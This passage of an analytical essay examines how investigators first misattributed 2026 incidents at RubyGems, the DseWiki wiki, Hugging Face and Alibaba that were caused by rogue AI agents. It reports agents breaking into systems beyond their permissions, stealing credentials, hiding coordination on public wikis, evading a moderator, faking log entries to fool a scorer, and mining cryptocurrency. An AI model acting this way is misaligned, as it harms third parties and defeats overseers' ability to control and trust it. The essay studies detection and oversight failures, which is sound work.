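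None of the five incidents involved an AI system pursuing a goal. Horizon and the water pump malfunctioned. Stuxnet comes closest, because it could operate without a person directing it, but people had written its instructions for a particular kind of plant. At Berkeley and in Solar Sunrise, the culprits were people. In each case, investigators eventually found a kind of cause they already knew about, even if they had not expected it, so these cases don't show how investigators would handle an unfamiliar one.

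Despite these limits, a few genuine examples are enough to show that investigators can have evidence against their explanation and still interpret it to fit. The clearest example is Mimlitz's username. It should have suggested that he had logged in, but the investigators took it as a sign that someone had stolen his password. The username was consistent with both explanations, so rereading the log could not have settled the matter, but asking Mimlitz where he had been in June could have. The freight company's lead would likewise have to look beyond the contractor's password, which either a thief or an AI agent could have used.

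## The RubyGems flood of May 2026, explained as a human campaign

In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Rogue AI activity was still an unfamiliar cause of such incidents. Security researchers described the flood in detail within days, but nobody publicly connected it with OpenAI's agents until September.

RubyGems is a store where programmers who use the Ruby language share packages of code, known as gems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reconstructed events from the packages the agents uploaded. The earliest package dates from 5 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, and on 12 May RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days. It reported on 13 May that the flood had stopped, and removed more than 500 packages. After sign-ups reopened, the agents published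 five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. Kitts and colleagues attributed the flood to OpenAI's agents on 11 September, and OpenAI then confirmed it.

The first descriptions of the flood came from people who were working to stop it. RubyGems described the traffic as a denial-of-service attack. Maciej Mensfeld, who works on RubyGems' security, called it a "major malicious attack" in a post that The Hacker News quoted. According to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, the attack targeted RubyGems' engineers and staff. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, called it "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

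None of them named a culprit, and The Hacker News said that nobody knew who was responsible. But its article then immediately discussed TeamPCP, a group that hides password-stealing code in popular packages, and the extortion gangs that profit from stolen passwords. This would probably have made a reader think of criminals.

### What Socket inferred from the code

The security company Socket published the most detailed early analysis on 13 May. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, named the campaign and tracked 155 packages and versions. The code in these packages fetched pages from the websites of three London councils, packed them into new gems and published the gems on RubyGems. The pages held meeting calendars, agendas and officials' contact details, much of which was already public.

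Edwards saw that the packages were a poor way to infect programmers' computers, since hardly anyone had downloaded them. He was less sure what they were for and offered four possibilities: registry spam, a proof-of-concept worm (a demonstration of a program that copies itself between machines), an automated scraper that used RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how to abuse a registry.

Spam would explain the volume and the junk names, but not why anyone would collect council agendas. The worm is the weakest of the four explanations, because Edwards himself later noted that the code did not spread by itself. A test of registry abuse would explain why the data was worthless, since a tester only needs something to upload.

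Edwards's description of an automated scraper was almost correct. Edwards had worked out from a few samples, while the incident was still going on, that software was collecting web pages and storing them in the registry. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and "retrieve public information". The phrase "automated scraper" could even cover an AI agent. But somebody normally writes a scraper and decides how it will work. Edwards did not ask whether a person had chosen this method, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to publish gems.

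In all his other inferences, Edwards assumes that a person wrote the code. One is based on its quality. The code saved the council pages in a way that avoids errors with unusual characters, which he took as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". It also set the right permissions on a file, which he thought characteristic of someone who had tried the technique before. Ten years earlier, these would have been good reasons to infer that a skilled programmer wrote it. By 2026, language models had learned from enormous amounts of published code and could reproduce such habits without that experience.

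Edwards also found three API keys, which are passwords that let a program publish packages. He called this a "compartmentalization strategy", meaning that if RubyGems cancelled one key, the attacker could still use the other two. But Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had opened many accounts. If separate agents used separate accounts, there would be several keys without anyone planning it. Edwards' report also reproduces a fourth key, in a different sample, which fits an unplanned collection of accounts at least as well as a three-part plan.

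The choice of data was harder to explain. Edwards suggested that the attacker might be collecting council pages to demonstrate what he could do to government systems. That would give the downloads a purpose, but downloading a public calendar would demonstrate little. The alternative is that somebody had set the agents questions whose answers were on those pages. Other OpenAI agents were doing similar research tasks at about the same time.

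Edwards wrote that the campaign was harder to classify because the data was public, and he left all four possibilities open. The Hacker News repeated them in a second article and said the goal was unclear because the information was public anyway. The evidence was odd under all four explanations, which suggested that the list might be incomplete, but neither Edwards nor The Hacker News raised the possibility of an AI agent in print. They may have considered one and set the idea aside, or assumed that the attacker had used AI to write the code and thought this too ordinary to mention.

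Some of the agents' own wording would have encouraged the mistake, because anyone who already suspected a criminal would have read it as an admission of guilt. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comment in the code that begins "malicious crawler", and Edwards listed files with names such as "evil" and "hack".

The assumption also affected Edwards's advice to companies, which was to search their machines for leftover files and find out how the code had got there. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had run code on the servers of RubyDoc, a site that automatically builds documentation for new gems, so some companies may have searched for an infection they never had. But RubyGems' decision to close sign-ups was sensible whoever was responsible.

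### The wiki moderator who deleted spam

Most of the evidence that later connected the flood with OpenAI came from DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that the wiki is not in Germany, although the press called it a German website. Its host, Helmut Leitner, is a retired software developer from Graz, Austria.

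OpenAI's agents used the wiki to cheat on a test. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, their task was to look up information on the web over several rounds, with much less time after the first. Some agents received questions that others had already answered. The researchers who studied the case think the agents were allowed to read web pages but not to post. The agents found that some old wikis let them post anyway, and left one another answers and guesses about the next questions. In the Reuters report *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) compare this to students sharing exam answers on the wall of a bathroom stall.

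Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what he took to be spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names, while other accounts give lower figures.

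The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand, working every evening for six weeks, according to Business Today (2026), but he couldn't keep up. On 19 June the agents worked out that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". They also impersonated an administrator, using an account with an almost identical name.

He had plainer clues than Edwards did. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the writers called themselves agents in their messages. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, quote a message in which the writer warned the others about the deletions and told them which backup page to try. Ordinary spammers want readers to click on something and have little reason to tell each other about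 the moderator's habits.

Reuters couldn't reach the wiki's operator, so we don't know what he thought was happening. His response was reasonable. Open wikis attract a lot of spam, anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and someone with a few minutes to spare each evening will delete junk before studying it. "Spam" was also a fair description. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the agents' behaviour on such sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But the word describes only what was posted, so a moderator can delete spam for weeks without wondering who is sending it.

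Leitner found out only recently that a swarm of OpenAI agents had used several of his wikis, according to Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten*. He told Reuters that responsibility lay with the people and organisations behind the agents. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* reports that the operator restricted editing to people with a password in early September. A password would have kept out spammers too, so mislabelling the activity as spam can't be the whole reason the restriction took three months.

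The wiki agents' behaviour suggests that some of the rogue agents of 2026 did try to hide. Seetharaman and Satter report that they shared ways to mask their behaviour and to keep their messages after a shutdown. But they were hiding from a moderator and from OpenAI's controls, and half of them did so under OpenAI's name, which is different from posing as a criminal gang to mislead investigators.

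### The Nightingale Collective's case

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx belong to the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group. Four people wrote the wiki report, published on 4 September, and three of them also wrote the one on RubyGems. After the July attack on Hugging Face, they searched the internet for signs of other rogue agents. They also asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent limited to reading might still be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, and they found the DseWiki messages in late August.

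They published their data along with the wiki report. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, found other sites within hours by giving the data to his own AI agent and telling it to look for the same odd names and phrases. Kitts and colleagues, who published their own analysis a week after the wiki report, credit him with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems.

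They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classed them as entirely AI-generated. They took this as evidence of an agent swarm, though they granted that it did not implicate OpenAI. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a human spammer in 2026 could easily have asked a language model to write the packages, and Pangram would have given the same result. The finding does undermine the idea that an experienced Ruby programmer wrote the packages, but it leaves open whether anyone was directing the AI.

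Hundreds of packages had names containing "oai", the first on 8 May. Fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and another listed a contact email address beginning with "openai". At least one name on the collective's list, "fooaid503724d", may contain the letters by chance, but there are far too many others for chance to explain. Someone trying to embarrass OpenAI could have chosen such names, and so could a customer experimenting with its products. But someone trying to embarrass the company would probably have wanted people to notice, and a three-letter abbreviation inside a string of random characters is an odd way to attract attention.

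Infosecurity Magazine reports that 1,397 packages mentioned an online page-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Many also mentioned a placeholder website that the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. The placeholder is weak evidence of a link to the wiki agents, because programmers commonly use it in examples. The page-reading service is more distinctive, but other people's software uses it too.

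The RubyGems agents had tried to get 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Most of the other files they sought were different, mainly data from UK local government, though Kitts and colleagues thought them very similar in character. Two unrelated programs could easily both request a file that thousands of people download every day, but even a few matches would be hard to explain by coincidence if hardly anyone downloaded the files. The wiki agents' questions were often obscure, such as how common cancer is in Iowa, which makes coincidence less plausible.

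Willison found the similarity to the wiki agents the most convincing part of the case, which seems right. Unlike the names, the similarity does not depend on what the agents called themselves. It also pointed to OpenAI, which had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The researchers had linked those agents to OpenAI partly through traffic from Microsoft's cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. They had also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations apparently connected with OpenAI visited the wiki.

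Kitts and colleagues had the public packages and had talked to RubyGems and RubyDoc, but they acknowledged that they had not seen the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds. They therefore couldn't say why the agents had chosen such a roundabout way to read public web pages.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It described their tasks as "benign", which may well be true of the questions they had to answer, but is generous to the incident as a whole, since Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had also tried to steal other users' API keys. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness, but the researchers could not rule it out entirely.

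In its statement on RubyGems, OpenAI did not say whether anybody had authorised the uploads. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company called the wiki incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. If the RubyGems agents were doing the same sort of work under similar restrictions, the flood was rogue AI activity too.

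### New evidence and a longer list

Some of this evidence was already public when Edwards wrote, and some did not yet exist.

| Clue | Available on 13 May? | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written code | Yes | A person used AI to write it |
| "oai" in names | Yes | A prank, a false trail or a customer's experiment |
| Public data with no obvious use | Yes | A test of registry abuse |
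| Methods and files shared with the DseWiki agents | No, the agents first posted there on 24 May | Coincidence |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack | No, it came on 21 July | The two incidents were unrelated |

Edwards could not have made the wiki connection, because the DseWiki messages were not yet available to compare. They were available by the end of June, and for more than two months anybody could have compared the two collections, but the packages kept their old label during that time. On 7 July, a public listing copied in Strobes' *MAL-2026-8174* (2026) described one of them, "oaidx6135652", simply as malware.

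Invented numbers can help separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of considering more hypotheses. Suppose an analyst in May thought a human campaign was 1,000 times more likely than rogue AI activity before looking at the packages, and the clues available that month were 20 times more likely if an AI had acted alone than if people had run the campaign. The odds are then 50 to 1 against the AI, a probability of about 2%, whereas an analyst who never considered an AI would give it a probability of zero on the same evidence.

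OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face made rogue agents in general more believable. If it raised the prior odds tenfold, the probability that such agents flooded RubyGems rises to about 17%. Suppose the wiki connection was also 100 times more probable if the same kind of agents had flooded RubyGems than if they had not. The probability then reaches about 95%, or about 67% without the July disclosure.

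On these numbers, a longer list in May would have barely changed the conclusion. An analyst who had thought of everything should still have said that people were probably responsible, but she would have had a reason to look at the "oai" names again and send OpenAI one email about them. Someone who thinks pranksters are common could put the likelihood ratio for the May clues at 2 instead of 20, and then even the email looks hard to justify.

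The calculation makes the two effects look more independent than they were. The Nightingale researchers found the wiki evidence because the Hugging Face attack had already led them to look for agents. Nobody who considered the RubyGems packages spam had reason to compare them with messages on an old wiki. So the main problem with leaving AI off the list was probably that nobody looked for evidence that could have changed the answer.

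The clues also look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. The letters "oai" stand out now, but in May they were scattered through many junk names, and the people reading those names were trying to keep a registry running.

### What OpenAI's own staff knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible for the RubyGems flood only after the Nightingale Collective had found it (Reuters, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). OpenAI had the agents' logs, so it should have been best placed to identify the agents.

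As far as the Nightingale report could tell, OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. When the report came out, Willison had therefore seen two possibilities, both of which he thought were bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after Hugging Face and the wiki, or it knew and chose to keep quiet. The Reuters account supports the first possibility, though it relies on anonymous sources. That account also fits OpenAI's 28 July update, which Malwarebytes (2026) paraphrases as saying that the company had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. By then the RubyGems packages had been public for more than two months.

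The wiki case looks different because Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before the researchers published and had kept it to themselves. If the researchers are right about the June visits to the wiki, somebody at OpenAI may have known much earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Asking OpenAI in May might not have settled the matter for a victim, because the company might have replied in good faith that it knew of nothing. A specific question with package names and times would still have given its staff something to search for, and they could have stopped the agents before the uploads of 18 June.

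Outsiders have continued to find such incidents first. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and loaded its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Wikimedia discovered this itself. Volunteers have also found traces like those on DseWiki at more than a dozen other sites. Axios reported in September that nobody had yet traced most of them to any company.

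## The Hugging Face intrusion: an AI recognised, its origin missed

In July 2026, two months after the RubyGems flood, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion. This time the victim said publicly within days that an AI was responsible, but it assumed that the AI was working for an attacker. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, already knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission. When it heard the news, it first asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

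### How Hugging Face recognised an AI

The main breach lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The intruder got in through servers that process the datasets users upload, collected passwords and keys, and spread to other parts of the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

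Hugging Face's monitoring software, which used a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, exposed the intrusion by connecting several warnings. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline in which Hugging Face explained that it had reconstructed the intruder's actions from the agent's own logs, left on a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that the agent had used as a base. Most victims have only their own logs and have to guess what the intruder did between logged events.

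The records covered thousands of small actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, and the intruder kept moving its control channel from one public service to another. OpenAI later worked out that the agents had gone from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Ordinary attack software can be as fast, but it normally follows a plan written beforehand, whereas this intruder kept finding new ways in.

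Hugging Face's staff also work with AI agents every day. They wrote in the disclosure that the incident matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. That forecast probably helped them recognise the AI, but it was about attackers who use AI, so it also suggested the wrong culprit.

### Two guesses about the model

Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the agents, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and jailbreaking it means getting around its restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls.

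Neither guess was right. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that two of its models took part: a research model that it never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use but which was running with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review led by the AI-testing non-profit METR, estimates that the research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI was testing both models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Nobody had jailbroken them, because OpenAI had itself switched off the filters that block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do.

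Hugging Face's two guesses cover only cases in which an outsider deliberately misuses a model that outsiders can get. They leave out a developer's unreleased model, whether the developer is testing it or somebody has stolen it. The guesses may have seemed to cover everything because most models people use are either hosted or open-weight.

Hugging Face treated the AI as a person's tool, although it never said that a person had given the orders, and the phrase "end to end" could describe an AI acting alone. The company wrote about an "attacker" unrestrained by any usage policy, and about AI making long campaigns cheaper to run. Those remarks make sense only if somebody had chosen the model and was running the campaign.

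Some of the evidence did point to OpenAI. On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had come up in the investigation. Neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed the name or how it interpreted it. An investigator could reasonably have thought that the intruder had also broken into OpenAI or had routed traffic through it. But one message to OpenAI could have helped to check this, much as one phone call to Mimlitz would have helped in the water-pump case.

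A similar clue appeared on 10 July, before the breach. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The classification was correct, but an automatic filter blocks bots without determining why a large AI company is sending them.

The choice of data was also odd for a thief. The agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, another set of hacking exercises that overlaps with ExploitGym. These files are much more useful to someone taking such a test than to an extortionist, although a rival AI developer might want them too. Hugging Face had also noticed that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research. This evidence would have justified asking OpenAI about the intrusion, but not accusing it, since an attacker could have obtained the same kind of software.

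### What OpenAI's staff saw from May to early July

OpenAI's report covers several months, but staff reconstructed much of it after the attack by searching old records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Readers therefore have to infer what employees believed at the time mostly from what they did.

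The trouble began with Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents without internet access could still install what they needed. In May, agents found that they could leave files there for each other, and these files grew into a message board. The first request for help came on 12 May from an agent that was stuck on a training task because a file was missing. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

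Staff noticed some of this at the time. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI then disallowed that access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, or whether anyone thought the behaviour might spread.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for ways to connect to other computers. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

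The responders correctly recognised that AI agents, not criminals, were responsible, and let them continue. OpenAI gives no reason, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the responders may have taken the hacking for expected test behaviour. If so, this was a default explanation inside the company, much as "criminals" is outside it. The responders don't seem to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

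Late on 4 July Artifactory stopped working. In August OpenAI attributed the outage to heavy use by the agents, but it didn't say when staff had worked this out. On 5 July, while restoring the service, responders found an account that nobody had authorised and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They opened a security incident instead of dismissing the outage as a software fault, which is how the freight company's database team had dismissed its crash.

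Their next steps suggest they knew the agents were involved. They revoked the agents' credentials, took the compromised server offline and closed the hole the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response at that time. This is hard to reconcile with the alert of 27 June, when responders had described the message board. The people who decided whether to restart the tests probably never learned of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again through another route.

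An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* described a similar habit: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." Patching is sensible, but staff who see an escape only as a flaw to fix may never ask what the agents were trying to do outside the sandbox. The Decoder also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not monitor its testing system by default.

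Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. A longer list of possible causes might have helped with the signs that staff missed, but not on 27 June, when they had the right explanation and didn't think it was serious.

### The May probing of Hugging Face accounts

Agents had also been using Hugging Face accounts since May, though OpenAI disclosed this only in August. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face credential already exposed online to look for the missing file. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a dataset page and set up a small relay for reaching other websites. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack.

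In September, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the researcher who first linked agents to the RubyGems packages, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also taken over two user accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network, though they saw no evidence that the agents had got in. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee".

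OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, which is partly true. In August it disclosed that an agent had used somebody's credential to look for a file, but not that agents had tested Hugging Face's servers.

Wiedermann-Möller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. Perhaps it could have, but catching the probing might not have been enough. Staff did catch forbidden internet access that month, and in June they found agents using Artifactory as a route into the network and left them running.

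Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether anyone there noticed the probing in May. An analyst who did would probably have seen two hijacked accounts, reset the passwords and closed the case as an ordinary account takeover.

### From customer to culprit in four days

By 16 July, some of OpenAI's staff knew that its agents had reached the internet in May, and others knew that agents had broken into an internal server. That day, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of autonomous agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists this contact under 16 July.

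Any customer might have asked the same thing, since Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. The people who asked may not have known about the earlier incidents, and those who had closed the hole in Artifactory may have thought the agents could no longer get out. But OpenAI does not mention anyone asking whether the agents might be its own. Unlike other customers, OpenAI could have searched its test records for Hugging Face's name.

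The delay mattered because the tests were still running. On 19 July agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own servers. A security tool had raised an alert about unusual account activity shortly after noon UTC that day, and responders linked it to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says it still had no sign then of a connection with Hugging Face.

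The connection emerged on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been storing in an account at an outside company. The responders made a routine request for Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder in its own systems.

This did not prove that the two incidents were the same, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated thief could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. All three matches would be very hard to explain as coincidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

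| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What OpenAI established later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Disallowed the access | Agents had left each other notes since 12 May and used exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 27 June | A port sweep, which they traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | Agents had gained administrator rights the day before |
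| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs of a break-in | Rebuilt the server and closed the hole | Heavy use by agents caused the outage, though OpenAI doesn't say when it learned this |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked about OpenAI's data, as a customer | Its own agents had carried out the attack |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs | The activity was connected with the Hugging Face attack |
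| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and recognised the link | |

Identifying the right AI took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure, compared with about four months for RubyGems. Luck helped, since the evidence was split between the victim and the developer, as Chocron and colleagues would have predicted, and was combined only because OpenAI was trying to cancel some credentials. By then, The Decoder reports, Hugging Face had brought in the FBI, whose agents would presumably have started by looking for a person.

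### What METR's review adds about detection

The METR review can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew, because its agreed scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response to the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their findings are therefore mainly about how detectable the agents were.

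Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, so anyone who had read it would have seen the problem. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI says its current automated monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be right, but OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

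About 700 agents joined the attack. In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases of an agent even considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

They also found more concealment than one would expect from the obvious traces at Hugging Face. Agents often worked out how to get past automatic security checks but rarely mentioned hiding from people. One proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it temporary network diagnostics. A human intruder might easily use the same disguise, so an investigator who recognised the change as malicious would still have had no reason to suspect an AI.

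The agents also tampered with OpenAI's records. In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran or the output was false. These were small trials, and the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer for ExploitGym, not human investigators. But victims depend on the developer's logs, so even small-scale tampering is a problem. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warn that it may have been too charitable to the agents, some of which were copies of it.

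Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. They had already worked out what answers to submit, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check. This motive is not on any standard list, and nobody at Hugging Face could have worked it out by asking who stood to gain from the attack.

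### Whether "rogue AI" hides a human decision

Some critics think that focusing on what the agents did obscures the people responsible. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) refers to "so-called rogue agents" and argues that they do what they are programmed to do. He was responding to a New York Times report of 29 September that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack, writing that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Times, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If this is accurate, people knew about the risk and chose to accept it.

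OpenAI's own findings support much of this objection. It chose to run the tests without its usual filters and set the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means. After the attack, it tested how often a model would break into systems it was supposed to leave alone. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, so OpenAI's choices about how to run the models greatly affected their behaviour.

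But none of this means a person directed the attack. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its test target. It is also misleading to say the agents were "programmed" to do it, because although training may have taught the models to look for shortcuts, nobody chose this one. The attack was rogue AI activity, and would have been even if OpenAI had been grossly negligent.

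The immediate cause of an incident and the responsibility for it are separate questions. In the Post Office cases, software errors created the false shortfalls, but that does not excuse the people who prosecuted postmasters over them. Similarly, OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion, but the responsibility may lie with whoever decided how to test them. Engadget's description of the incident as "a failure of safeguards" is therefore compatible with OpenAI's acknowledgement, quoted in the same article, that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

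On 16 July, Hugging Face needed to know the immediate cause, because no one could stop the agents until it found out whose they were. It could hardly have suspected OpenAI of negligence without first suspecting OpenAI's agents. A court or regulator deciding who is liable would need to examine the warnings, the deadlines and the missing safeguards. An investigator who had concluded that criminals were responsible would have been wrong about both the immediate cause and the liability.

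The objection is still a useful check on OpenAI's account. The company describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" involving a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with what its staff had seen in May, June and early July. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But it was already clear on 27 June that an AI was behind the activity, and the decision to let the test continue was a human one.

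## First explanations given to other AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions at more than a dozen organisations besides RubyGems, the DseWiki site and Hugging Face. In most of these cases, we don't know what the people affected first thought had happened. Some never noticed anything. Others may have noticed, but no published account includes their first explanation. We can't infer from either group that people explained the activity wrongly.

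### The mining alerts at Alibaba

One team did get the explanation wrong while training the AI responsible. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were developing an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. ROME did its tasks by writing and running code on Alibaba's cloud servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the team met urgently early one morning because the company's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

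The researchers write that they "initially treated this as a conventional security incident", such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. These match two of the usual default explanations, a software fault and criminals. Both were sensible guesses, because thieves often break into cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, and a firewall alert identifies the server but not who gave the command.

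But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The timing alone would not have ruled out an outsider, since a booby-trapped software package could also start mining whenever the agent ran it. The researchers found more important evidence in the model's logs, where they saw the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one instance it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets a computer outside send commands back in. It had also diverted some of the team's processors to mining. Neither tunnels nor mining were requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

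*Let It Flow* gives no dates, so the researchers may have believed their first explanation for a day or for several weeks. It also doesn't say whose computer was at the other end of the tunnel, a detail that would help to rule out an outsider completely. Still, the researchers had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, and they describe the mistake and how they corrected it.

Alibaba's researchers could correct the first explanation because their company had both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs. The freight company had only its own evidence. The researchers also had repeated violations to compare. If the alerts had stopped after the first morning, they might well have tightened the firewall and closed the case.

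### Break-ins that nobody noticed

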